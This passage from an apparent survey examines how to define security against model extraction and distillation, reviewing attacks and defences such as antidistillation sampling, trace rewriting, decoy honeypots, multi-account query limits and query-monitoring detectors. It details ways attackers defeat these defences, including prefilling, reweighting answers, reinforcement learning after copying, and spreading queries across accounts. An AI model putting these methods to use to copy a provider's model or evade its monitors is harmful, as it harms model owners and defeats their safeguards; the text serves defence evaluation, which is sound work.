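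The attacker's examples may even be better than the owner's. Loan outcomes are noisy, since a sound applicant may lose their job, but the lender's decisions all follow one rule. Noise can make learning much harder. An algorithm can efficiently find a linear classifier that fits every label, if one exists. But if the best one fits only 99% of the labels, and the exceptions may be chosen maliciously, no efficient algorithm can always find one that fits even 51%, unless P = NP.

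But the owner may have had something the attacker lacks. Public-key encryption is the extreme case. Kearns and Valiant observed that anyone can produce examples of decryption by encrypting their own messages, yet learning to decrypt from these examples would break the system. Angluin and Kharitonov extended this to learners who can also request decryptions, for systems designed to withstand such requests. The person who made the keys never had to learn decryption from examples, because they started with a secret, such as the two prime factors of a large number.

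A trained model usually has no such secret, but its owner may have had better data, labels or computers than the attacker has. A hospital may own scans that an attacker can't obtain or generate. Its radiologists may have outlined every tumour in the training images, while the service returns only "refer" or "don't refer". The training run may also have cost more than the attacker can spend, though this protects the owner only if copying costs about as much as training. In Hinton's speech experiment, copying took far less data than training.

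The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a successful training run shows only that the algorithm can find some accurate model, not that it would find the same one again. When Jagielski and colleagues repeated training with the same data and the same random choices, the resulting models still fell well short of 99% agreement. Successful training is therefore evidence that an attacker could match the model's task accuracy, but not that they could reach 99% fidelity.

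None of these advantages would help the lender, whose model is too simple to protect once it returns exact probabilities. A proof of security might be possible for the hospital, but it would have to state how many scans the attacker has, what labels come with them and how much computing power the attacker can use.

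## What the attacker could achieve without the service

Suppose a rival copies a photograph classifier, and the copy is right 78% of the time. Using only public data, the rival could have trained a model that is right 74% of the time, so access to the service added four percentage points. A defence that lowers the copy's accuracy to 75% removes three of those four points, even though the copy still looks almost as good as before.

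A definition can express this as a difference. Let R be everything the attacker has before sending a query: inputs, labels, public models and computing time. Let s be the average score that the attacker cares about, such as task accuracy or fidelity. The attacker's advantage from q queries is

Adv(q) = max over A of s(A with R and q answers) − max over B of s(B with R alone)

Here A ranges over every way of building a model with the service, and B over every way of building one without it. Both have the same data and computing time, since otherwise the advantage would include the value of any extra data or computing time. The advantage can't be negative, because A can ignore the service's answers and do whatever the best B does.

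### What attackers save

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tests the usual assumption that model extraction saves an attacker the cost of collecting data, labelling it and training a model. It argues that published attacks implicitly rely on the attacker being able to sample from the owner's data distribution. Attack papers also change the attacker's data and the rule for choosing queries at the same time, so readers can't tell which of the two made an attack succeed.

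To separate them, Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the owner's training inputs, without labels, and let the attacker query only those. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy made with 10% of the owner's inputs | 79.21% | 77.85% |
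| Copy made with 50% of the owner's inputs | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The owner's model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

In a further experiment, the attacker could also send other inputs, such as random noise or unrelated photographs, up to the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, these inputs improved the accuracy of an attacker with 1% of the owner's photographs by up to 50%. An attacker with half the photographs gained at most 1.4%.

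In one test, Shafran and colleagues replaced the service's answers with the true labels. The attacker reached nearly the same accuracy with the service's probabilities, its top labels or the true labels, and the service's answers didn't speed up training. They conclude that an attacker with enough of the right inputs uses the service only as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels. This may not hold for every task. In Hinton's speech experiment, a model trained on 3% of the data did much better with another model's probabilities than with plain labels.

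The advantage depends on whether R includes labels. If the attacker could get the true labels elsewhere, the service added almost nothing. If the attacker had no labels and could only guess among the ten classes, the service raised the accuracy of the copy made with half the photographs by about 82 points.

Shafran and colleagues compare the price of querying the service with the price of labelling data. At Amazon's rate of four cents an image, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would cost $2,400. One attack that generates its own inputs needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling only if a query costs less than $0.00012. At Amazon's 2016 price for predictions it would cost $2,000, only $400 less than labelling. An attack that uses 3,000 of the owner's photographs breaks even at 80 cents a query, but this compares the attacker's costs with the owner's cost of labelling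 the whole dataset. Without the service, the attacker could have those 3,000 photographs labelled for $120, so the service can save the attacker at most $120.

Shafran and colleagues also asked why irrelevant inputs help an attacker. The lender scores every application with the same formula, so even an all-zero application reveals the intercept. A neural network need not behave so uniformly. When they altered their classifier to give misleading answers whenever it was unsure, the irrelevant inputs helped much less. The change also hurt honest users, because the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% at a mild setting and to 60.4% at a stronger one. The test therefore does not show that an owner could make irrelevant inputs useless without much harm to honest users.

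Later work suggests that attackers need less than Shafran and colleagues thought. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 pictures from a public image generator, received only labels, and made copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers that were 74% to 79% accurate. However, if an attacker asks a generator for a frog, the request already serves as a label for the picture. A fair baseline would be a model trained on the same pictures with the requests as labels.

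### Comparing with random examples

A definition could give B weaker access instead of none. Suppose B receives the service's answers to q random inputs, while A may choose its q inputs. The service is then secure if choosing the inputs gives A no advantage over B. Canetti and Karchmer's simulator also works from random examples.

Under this baseline, the lender that returns exact probabilities counts as secure, even though any customer can copy its model. Twenty-one random applications determine the model as well as 21 chosen ones, so the advantage is zero.

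If the lender returns only decisions and only income varies, ten chosen queries locate the approval threshold about as precisely as a thousand random examples. The attacker therefore has a clear advantage with ten queries but almost none with 10,000, because that many random examples also give an excellent copy.

For image classifiers, choosing queries carefully seems to matter less. Shafran and colleagues cite work in which carefully choosing which CIFAR-10 photographs to label improved accuracy by up to 7% when researchers labelled 5% of them. The random-example baseline suits an owner who accepts that ordinary use will gradually reveal the model and only wants to stop customers from speeding this up, but not an owner who wants to prevent copying.

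### Comparing with a student trained alone

*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and Yang, 2025) uses a third baseline, which comes from earlier work by Yang and Ye. The baseline is the accuracy that a student, the smaller model that learns from the original, reaches when trained alone with label smoothing. Label smoothing slightly softens the true labels, so a picture of a frog might count as 91% frog and 1% each of nine other classes. A model is distillable with respect to a student if some distillation method makes the student more accurate than this baseline, and undistillable if no method does.

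The reasoning behind the baseline is that nobody has a reason to copy a model if training alone works as well. To build such a model, Ye and colleagues try to make its answers uninformative beyond the label. For each true label y, they take the average answer s_y and measure how far the answers q_x to individual pictures lie from it:

I(X; Ŷ | Y) = average of KL(q_x, s_y)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If it is zero, every frog gets the same answer, so a student learns nothing from the answers about how frogs differ.

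An attacker can magnify small differences by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 0.5, for example, the answer (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). Ye and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the measure small even at the power that makes it largest.

Ye and colleagues tested eight pairs of models and students with seven distillation methods, and every distilled student did worse than the one trained alone, sometimes by a tiny margin. In one pair, the best distilled student scored 60.58% and the student trained alone scored 60.61%. A rival defence failed the same test because a distilled student scored 72.67% and the one trained alone scored 72.65%. The definition has no tolerance, so differences this small determine whether a model counts as undistillable. They acknowledge that they have no proof of undistillability, and a single better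 distillation method would overturn the result.

The student trained alone also has all the true labels. For an attacker without labels, an "undistillable" model can be very useful. KnockoffNets, one of the seven methods, trains only on inputs and the model's predictions. Against one of the protected models, it trained a student to 66.89% accuracy on a task with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%. For that pair of networks, KnockoffNets scored lower against each of the seven other defences in the comparison, but this was not true of the other pairs.

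### The knowledge-extraction game

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, define advantage for attacks on language models through a game:

1. The challenger sets up the model and, if there is one, the defence. The attacker knows the tasks that matter and the query budget B, but nothing about the defence.
2. The attacker sends B queries, always choosing the candidate about which its own model is most uncertain, and trains on the answers.
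3. The challenger tests the attacker's model on the tasks.

The advantage is

Adv = Utility(attacker's model after B queries) − Utility(attacker's model before the first query)

The attacker wins if this exceeds a threshold γ. The baseline is the unmodified starting model, which may be weaker than the best model the attacker could train without the service.

Dai and Dong's defence is a honeypot. For each field, they collect 1,500 decoys, which are accurate but useless topics, such as the ancient theory of the four humours in medicine. When a customer's queries look like extraction, the service adds a sentence to its answer that mentions a decoy. The attacker in their main experiment finds new questions by looking for names in earlier answers, so it asks about the decoy. The answer to that question mentions three more. In one run, 90.5% of the attacker's queries after detection were about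 decoys.

They also offer a theorem meant to give a lower bound on the wasted share of the budget. In their example, the proof shows that each query after detection has at least a 3/13 chance of going to a decoy, so the expected share is at least about 23%. The theorem instead gives 99.5%, which is the chance that at least one of 20 queries goes to a decoy. The measured share was 90.5%, below the theorem's supposed minimum.

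In the encryption game, the attacker knows the algorithm and may use any efficient strategy. Dai and Dong's game fixes the strategy and hides the defence from the attacker. In their experiments, the defence was much less effective when the attacker changed strategy. With 500 queries, it reduced agreement between copy and original on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 62.3% to 54.1%. The reduction was 0.9 points when the attacker sent questions like those in the exam, and 1.1 points when an attacker who knew about the detector disguised the queries and split them across 20 sessions. These two smaller reductions are within the variation between repeated runs.

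The original model, GPT-4.1, answered 78.0% of the MedQA questions correctly, while the undefended copy scored 58.3% and the defended copy 50.1%. Dai and Dong don't report a score for their starting model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, but *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) reports 58.7%. If that figure applies here, the attacker gained nothing from 500 queries even without the defense, and so had already lost the game. An attacker facing the defense could discard the damaged copy and keep the starting model.

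The two papers may have tested the model differently, which can change the score by several points. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a MedQA score as high as 66.3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Only testing the starting model under Dai and Dong's conditions would resolve the question.

### Public data, open models and expensive labels

Suppose a company trains its spam filter on a public labelled data set. A rival with enough computing power can do the same, so the service gives the rival almost no advantage in task accuracy. The company may still want to stop a spammer from copying the filter's mistakes. If a filter trained without the service would agree with the company's on 82% of messages, and a copy made with the service agrees on 99%, then the service added 17 percentage points of fidelity. The score in the definition therefore has to match the attacker's goal.

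An open-weight model, which anyone can download, raises the baseline before the attacker sends a query. Oliynyk and colleagues copied a small classifier in two ways, using the same 1,000 photographs and the same number of labels from the service each time. A copy trained from scratch was 50.26% accurate, while one that started from a network already trained on a large public image collection was 82.20% accurate, though that network also had a different architecture. In their survey of attack designs, they found that papers often omit whether the copy started from a pretrained network, so readers can't tell how much of its score came from the queries.

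Testing the unmodified downloaded model isn't enough either, because the attacker could improve it in other ways. *HuatuoGPT-o1* starts from the same LLaMA model as Dai and Dong's attacker, and further training raised its MedQA score from 58.7% to 72.6%. This training took place before GPT-4.1, the service that Dai and Dong's attacker queried, existed, so the improvement didn't depend on that service.

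Such training can draw on other companies' models, however, so a definition has to say whether B may use them. Suppose two companies sell equally good answers, and either service would raise a rival's model from 58% to 70%. Each service adds nothing if the rival already has the other, so both companies could truthfully claim to give no advantage, even though together they raised the rival's model by 12 points.

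The three baselines differ most for a hospital whose only secret is its radiologists' labels. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 unlabelled scans and enough money to have 500 of them labelled. The attacker queries the service about all 10,000 and makes a copy that is right 90% of the time. The invented figures below show how much of that accuracy appears to come from the service.

| What the attacker has in the comparison | Accuracy | Apparent gain from the service |
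|---|---|---|
| The scans and 500 purchased labels | 80% | 10 points |
| The service's answers to 10,000 random scans | 90% | None |
| The true labels of all 10,000 scans | 91% | None |

Only the comparison without access shows the hospital's loss. In the other two, the attacker starts with the labels, or close substitutes for them, so they measure only what the service adds to those. Shafran and colleagues identify medical data as a case where there may be no cheaper source of labels, so the service is worth attacking because it supplies them.

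### A baseline nobody can measure

The baseline in the encryption game is exactly one half. In the formula for model extraction, the baseline depends on B, which ranges over every training method, including those nobody has invented. If somebody trains a model without the service and it scores 74%, the baseline is at least 74%, but the experiment can't rule out a method that would reach 77%.

Not knowing how well an attacker could do without the service is less of a problem for an owner trying to prove security than for one trying to prove harm. Suppose an owner can prove that no attacker with the service exceeds 78%. A single model that reaches 74% without the service then shows that the attacker's advantage is at most four points, and a better training method could only lower that bound. But an owner who accuses a rival of gaining four points has to show that the rival couldn't have exceeded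 74% alone, and no experiment can establish that.

A definition can avoid relying on the unknown maximum by naming a reference method, as Ye and colleagues do with label smoothing. Anyone can then run the comparison, but the result depends on the reference. If the reference reaches only 70%, the service appears to have added eight points to the accuracy of the copy that scores 78%, instead of four. If the reference has labels that real attackers lack, the service may appear to have added nothing. The definition would therefore have to specify the reference's data, labels, starting model and computing time as well as its training method.

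## What the attacker is assumed able to do

Learning theorists usually limit an attacker's queries and computing time. Those limits are not enough for language models, because what an attacker learns from a thousand queries also depends on which inputs they have and what the service lets them do with each one. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker by a triple (Q, D, P), where Q is the query budget (total calls), D is the data budget (distinct inputs), and P is the interface profile. The interface profile covers what customers may send, what they receive, and what the provider does to an answer before returning it.

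The lender's model gives the same application the same score every time, so repeating a query is a waste and Q and D hardly need separating. A language model can give ten different answers to the same question, and the attacker can keep the best. The attacker can repeat questions if Q is larger than D, but has to choose which ones to send if Q is smaller. Raising Q may cost a cent per call, while raising D may require somebody to write a good new question. Libon and colleagues know of no earlier work on extracting language models that separates the two budgets.

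The interface profile can change from one release to the next. Some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. DeepSeek supports it, and Anthropic supported it on earlier Claude models but dropped it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities. A claim about a defence therefore applies to one version of one service.

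Libon and colleagues don't count computation the attacker does on their own machines, because the provider can't control it. If this computation were unlimited, it would rule out every security proof that rests on cryptography, so a definition that relies on such a proof has to limit computing time as well. It also has to specify how many accounts the attacker holds, what they know about the defence, and whether they have correct answers for their inputs.

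### Altering the text a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is valuable to an attacker because it shows how to solve the problem. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alters the trace as the model generates it. The method aims to make a copy trained on altered traces perform worse than one trained on ordinary traces, while keeping the traces likely under the original model so that customers still get good answers.

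The owner doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so the method uses a stand-in called the proxy. For each candidate for the next token, it estimates Δ, the amount by which the proxy's error on some chosen task would rise if the proxy trained on that token. It then picks the next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the probability the original model gives the token, τ is the temperature, and λ is the strength of the defence. The temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose τ is 1 and there are two candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the more likely token and 1 for the other, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4e (about 1.09). The less likely token then has a 64% chance of being chosen instead of 40%.

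The original tests assumed an attacker who trains on the traces exactly as received. Under that assumption, a model could still solve 70% of the problems while producing traces that made the copy worse than it was before training. Raising the temperature also makes traces less useful for training, but it did not harm the copy as much until the model's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

Other defences wait until the trace is finished. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, have another model rewrite it, and they state their goal as two inequalities:

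accuracy of a copy trained on clean traces − accuracy of a copy trained on rewritten traces > δ

accuracy of the original − accuracy of the original after rewriting ≤ ε

This is close to a security definition, where δ is the protection and ε is the permitted utility loss. But both copies come from ordinary fine-tuning, so the inequalities don't cover an attacker who trains differently. Ma and colleagues report that their method reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 61.3%.

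Ma and colleagues' utility condition counts only final answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewritten traces they had published for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to 2. The service's reported accuracy rose slightly, but a customer who wanted to see the working would have lost nearly all of it.

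### One defence against several attackers

Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling to show how much assumptions about the attacker matter. The original model was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker had 5,231 GSM8K problems and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. They focused on five defence strengths at which the original model still solved at least 70% of problems.

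The first attacker is the one from the original tests, who sends each problem once and trains on the responses. The defence looks strong against this attacker. When the original model lost about 20% in accuracy, the copy lost about 40%, and at higher strengths of the defence the copy ended up worse than an untrained one.

The attacker could then clean the collected text before training. This took no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence works, yet it raised the copy's performance above its untrained level at all five defence strengths. The original threat model did not rule this out, so the earlier results overstated the protection even under their own assumptions.

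Libon and colleagues then raised the query budget. With at least 10,462 queries, twice the number of problems, the copy did almost as well at the defence's three lowest strengths as with no defence. The number of queries mattered far more than how the attacker distributed them. An attacker with only 5,231 queries gained little by repeating some problems and skipping others.

Finally, they let the attacker prefill the start of each answer. Prefilling a single token raised the copy's accuracy by about five percentage points, and with the larger query budgets the copy regained almost all its lost accuracy at all five defence strengths. The defence changes the model's choice most often when several next tokens have similar probabilities. A fixed opening concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so the defence changes fewer tokens in the answer.

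Libon and colleagues did not try to find the strongest possible attack. They used only one data set, and they didn't vary the number of problems or test an interface that returns probabilities. Their results show that the first figures overstated how well the defence works, but they do not set an upper limit on how well a better attacker could do.

### As many queries as an honest customer

If doubling the query budget can reverse the verdict on a defence, somebody has to justify the budget. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving it from the harm the defence does to honest customers. A customer of a degraded service will sometimes get a wrong answer and have to ask again. The matched-utility budget gives the attacker the same allowance:

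Q = D × the average number of queries an honest user needs to get a correct answer

If the defence makes honest users ask 1.5 times per problem on average, an attacker with 5,231 problems gets about 7,850 queries. Strengthening the defence in a way that worsens the service also increases the attacker's budget, so an owner can't improve the result merely by making the service less reliable.

At the higher strengths, where the defence hurts honest users most, this budget was enough for a near-complete recovery. Libon and colleagues interpolated this result from the budgets they tested. They estimated the average only from the more than 90% of problems that the service solved within 16 attempts, so the true budget would be larger.

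The rule depends on people being able to recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with solutions, and the attacker in these experiments asked again only when an answer was wrong. An honest customer who already had the solution would have no reason to ask. The rule fits programming better, because a customer can run a program to see whether it works. D alone is also an incomplete description of the attacker's data, because 5,231 problems with solutions are more useful to an attacker than 5,231 without.

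### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues hold the questions and the interface fixed and ask what an attacker can do with the answers already collected. They describe this as a minimax game in which the model's owner chooses the defence that leaves the attacker's best response as weak as possible.

The game needs a value function v(x, y), which measures how much training on answer y to question x would help the copy. It also needs two budgets. The fidelity budget ε limits how far the owner may move the released answers away from the original model's, measured by average KL divergence. The adaptation budget ρ limits, in the same units, how far the attacker may reweight the released answers in training. With ρ = 0 the attacker is passive and gives every answer equal weight. The value of the game is

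V(ε, ρ) = min over the owner's choices of max over the attacker's choices of the average of v(x, y)

Allouah and colleagues proved what each side should do against a fixed opponent. Write p_ref for the original model's probabilities, p_rel for the released ones, and p_eff for the attacker's weights in training. Then

attacker: p_eff(y | x) is proportional to p_rel(y | x) · e^(ηv(x, y))

owner: p_rel(y | x) is proportional to p_ref(y | x) · e^(−λv(x, y))

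η and λ are zero or positive and grow with the budgets. The owner makes useful answers rarer, and the attacker gives more weight to the useful ones that remain.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, one useful (v = 1) and one not (v = 0). With λ = 1, the owner cuts the useful answer's probability from 50% to 27%, which uses a fidelity budget of about 0.11. An attacker with η = 1 multiplies that answer's weight by e, which brings its probability back to 50% and uses an adaptation budget of about 0.12. The two changes cancel whenever η equals λ and both sides agree about v, since the two exponentials multiply to 1. In practice the cancellation will be imperfect, because the attacker can't give weight to an answer they never received and each side has to estimate v with its own model.

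Antidistillation sampling approximates the owner's best response for one choice of v, based on how training on an answer would change the proxy's error. Allouah and colleagues also tried a cheaper choice, which compares how likely the original and a small proxy are to give the answer. The best response is then a blend of the two models' probabilities, which they call Product-of-Experts. On GSM8K, with the same kinds of model as Libon and colleagues used, they found:

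| Defence | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of a passive attacker's copy | Accuracy of an adaptive attacker's copy | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Reweighting raised the copy's accuracy against antidistillation sampling by about 50% in relative terms. On MATH, a harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 9% to 13%. Antidistillation sampling looked better against a passive attacker, but against an adaptive one, the defence that needs less compute did at least as well, though the difference is close to the statistical error.

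The attacker in these tests sent no further queries, so Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound. In a separate run, the cruder method of discarding visibly damaged answers raised the passive copy's accuracy by only 2.6 points. Reweighting raised it by 15.7 points more than discarding did. An owner who tested only against attackers who discard bad answers would have concluded that the defence worked.

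The adaptation budget ρ is harder to interpret than a query budget because it doesn't correspond to anything the attacker has to buy. An attacker can reweight answers as much as they like, although putting all the weight on a few answers leaves little to train on. The attacker also needs a way to estimate v, such as further problems with solutions, and ρ doesn't measure whether they have one.

### Training that continues after distillation

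The experiments so far test the copy as soon as it has trained on the service's answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker train the copy further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to each problem and training favours the correct ones. This needs no more queries, only computing time and problems whose answers the attacker can check.

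The tests used antidistillation sampling at two usable strengths, which cut the original model's accuracy by a tenth and by three tenths. The table shows the copied model's average accuracy on three sets of maths problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Answers the copy trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
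|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Weakly defended | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderately defended | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the Qwen model, reinforcement learning removed the effect of the defence. But on average the defence had little to protect, because reinforcement learning alone reached 40.3% and the undefended answers added only 0.3 points. Minerva, one of the two harder sets, provides better evidence, because the undefended answers added 2.5 points to the score from reinforcement learning alone and the defended answers added almost as much.

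The Llama model gave the opposite result. The gap between undefended and weakly defended answers grew from 1.4 points to 5.6, and an attacker would have done better to ignore the defended service and use reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defended original may have been a worse teacher, and they accept that the defence can work in some cases, which is a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. The models they trained this way were all small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were all mathematical.

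They also examined a defence that commercial services already use, hiding the full reasoning and returning a summary. In a test with open models, a copy trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries was at first worse than one trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did about equally well on the harder problems. They found similar final results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A test that stopped after distillation would therefore have overstated how well summaries protect against extraction.

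### Ten accounts with a thousand queries each

The query budget in a definition has to cover every account the attacker controls. With K accounts and T queries per account, the budget is Q = K × T. Suppose a service limits each account to 1,000 queries, and an attacker needs 10,000 answers to make a good copy. The owner could correctly prove that no one can make a good copy from 1,000 answers, but an attacker with ten accounts could still make one by training on the answers from all of them.

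A limit per account still helps if accounts are hard to get. If opening an account hypothetically costs $50, ten cost $500. Lowering the limit to 100 queries would raise the attacker's cost to $5,000, but it would also cut off every honest customer who needs more than 100. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that attackers have used multiple accounts in different locations, which makes their queries hard to link.

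Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe a defence meant to make extra accounts less useful. It controls the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, without changing the model's probabilities. The service sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers. Within one account every answer uses fresh numbers, so an honest customer gets exactly the same service as without the defence. But if ten accounts each send their first question in the same group, all ten answers use the same random numbers and tend to be similar.

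In the simplest case, where the model generates samples without being asked a question, the ten accounts receive identical outputs, so nine of them add nothing. Diao and colleagues bound the difference between the copy's error on the collected data and its error in general. With K accounts making T queries each, the bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but under the defence only in proportion to 1/√T. For ten accounts with 1,000 queries each, these two expressions equal 0.01 and about 0.032. When customers ask questions, the rate under the defence becomes 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups that the attacker's task involves, and the bound gains further terms for differences within a group. The defence therefore works best against an attacker who has many accounts and wants one narrow skill.

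These are upper bounds on the attacker's error, but a security proof needs a lower bound that holds for every attacker. Diao and colleagues cite results showing that such bounds are tight up to constants, but their analysis covers only attackers who train on all the data with equal weight. They acknowledge that an attacker who worked out the grouping could plan queries around it, and they offer no formal guarantee against this.

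In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.6% of GSM8K problems before distillation, 73.4% after training on ordinary answers, and 62.7% after training on answers from the defended service. The defence removed about a third of the gain, leaving the attacker with 19 percentage points. It would not help the lender, whose scores involve no randomness.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

In the encryption game, the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. Diao and colleagues' defence also has a key, a secret number that helps generate the random numbers. But the defence also keeps its grouping of questions secret, and an attacker can investigate that grouping by using the service.

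Concealment matters even more for the defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026). It changes the style of a model's reasoning, for example by adding digressions or heavy jargon, but only for customers whom a detector has flagged. These customers aren't told, so that they keep paying for poor data. An attacker who knew about the defence could open a second account and compare the answers.

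Details of a method can also leak. Libon and colleagues describe how leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two measures that alter what customers see or what the model receives. One summarised the model's reasoning between steps, and the other inserted descriptions of tools that didn't exist. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes but has to invent a new method if the method leaks. A definition should therefore assume that the attacker knows the method and that only the key is secret.

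### Putting a price on each assumption

One objection to granting the attacker every power is that no defence could then meet the definition. Cheng and colleagues proved that an attacker with unlimited queries can copy any useful service, and hardness results from cryptography don't help against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Since every defence would fail, the definition wouldn't distinguish good defences from bad ones.

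A definition can grant the attacker most powers and openly limit the rest. Sometimes a single limit is enough. If a lender returns only decisions, an attacker needs at least 200 queries to tell apart all the models the lender might hold, whatever the attacker knows and however fast their computers are. The only assumption is that the attacker makes fewer than 200 queries. The guarantee is true but obviously useless, because 200 queries cost two cents.

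Libon and colleagues propose setting the budgets by what an attacker could afford relative to their next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. This also suggests a limit on local computation, since an attacker gains nothing by spending more on a copy than it would cost to train an equally good model independently. Libon and colleagues also recommend matching the interface profile to the deployed service and testing each defence against several attackers.

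The owner could state the attacker's limit as a sum of money. Suppose questions cost 50 cents each to write, queries cost one cent, and accounts cost $50. An attacker who buys 5,000 questions, 10,000 queries and ten accounts spends $3,100, not counting computing. A claim of security against anyone with $3,100 has to hold however the attacker spends the money. For example, the attacker might write fewer questions and ask each one more often, and Libon and colleagues' results suggest that repeating questions can be worth the money.

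Ngo and Chattopadhyay clearly state their main assumption, that the owner has a detector, but treat its accuracy as out of scope. The detector's accuracy largely determines the cost of the attack. If it flags nine in ten of the attacker's accounts, the attacker needs about 100 accounts instead of ten to collect 10,000 unaltered answers at 1,000 per account, which raises the cost from $500 to $5,000. The attacker also needs some way to tell which accounts escaped detection. If the detector flags only half the accounts, the attacker needs 20, which cost $1,000.

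A definition can limit the attacker's computing time, but it can't set a similar limit on the choice of training method. Reweighting and reinforcement learning both take computing time, but once somebody has published the idea of using them, any attacker can adopt it. The definition therefore has to cover every training method that fits within the time limit, including those that nobody has tried yet.

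## Definitions for defences that monitor queries

When a defence relies on a detector, how hard an attack is depends on how often the detector catches the attacker. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies how good such a detector can be in observational defences such as PRADA, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. The work began as Karchmer's *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction* (2022).

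### Completeness and soundness

Karchmer sets two requirements for an observational defence. The defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model. Both are needed because a defence could be complete by letting everyone in, or sound by turning everyone away, including honest customers.

Karchmer's summary gives these requirements in words, and the formulas here are a reconstruction. Let f be the owner's model, D the distribution of honest customers' inputs, and M a monitor that reads a customer's q queries and accepts or rejects the customer. Then

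completeness: Pr[M accepts q inputs drawn from D] ≥ 1 − α

soundness: Pr[M accepts A's q queries and A's copy is good] ≤ β, for every efficient attacker A

A copy is good if it disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the monitor may wrongly reject at most 1% of honest customers, and no attacker may have more than a 5% chance of both escaping detection and obtaining a good copy.

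With definitions like these, Karchmer can give a simple argument for security, which abstracts from what earlier defences were trying to do:

1. The monitor ensures that a customer it accepts gets nothing more useful than answers to random inputs from D.
2. Nobody can efficiently make a good copy of a typical model of this kind from answers to random inputs.
3. So no attacker whom the monitor accepts can make a good copy.

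Karchmer uses average-case hardness, because the assumption has to hold for typical models.

The lender's model doesn't satisfy this assumption. If the lender returns exact probabilities, 21 random applications are enough to determine the model, and a broker who handles 50 applications a week sends that many in three days. Any monitor that allows the broker's queries for a week therefore also allows the broker to copy the model, whatever statistical test it uses. Monitoring is useful only for models that are hard to copy from ordinary inputs but easy to copy from chosen ones.

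### Parities with noise

A parity function with noise fits this description. Each input has n yes/no features, written as ones and zeros, and a secret list s marks some of the features. The model answers 1 if an odd number of the marked features are present and 0 otherwise, but it gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability below one half.

Suppose there are four features and no noise. An attacker sees that the input 1100 gets the answer 1, 0110 gets 1, 1110 gets 0, and 0101 gets 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these answers are four equations:

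s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

s₂ + s₄ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0, s₁ = 1 and s₄ = 0, so the secret list is 1010. If noise had changed the answer for 1110 from 0 to 1, the same steps would give 0101, which is wrong in every position.

With four features, the attacker can get around the noise by testing all 16 possible lists against some more examples. With 1,000 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, which is too many to test. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) gave a faster method that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n features. Ignoring constants, that is still around 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 features. In *Lecture 19*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Ozer and Yun (2026) describe it as the fastest method known.

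The learning parity with noise assumption, or LPN, is that no efficient algorithm can even tell the noisy answers from coin flips. For random inputs and a random secret list, every efficient test T must satisfy

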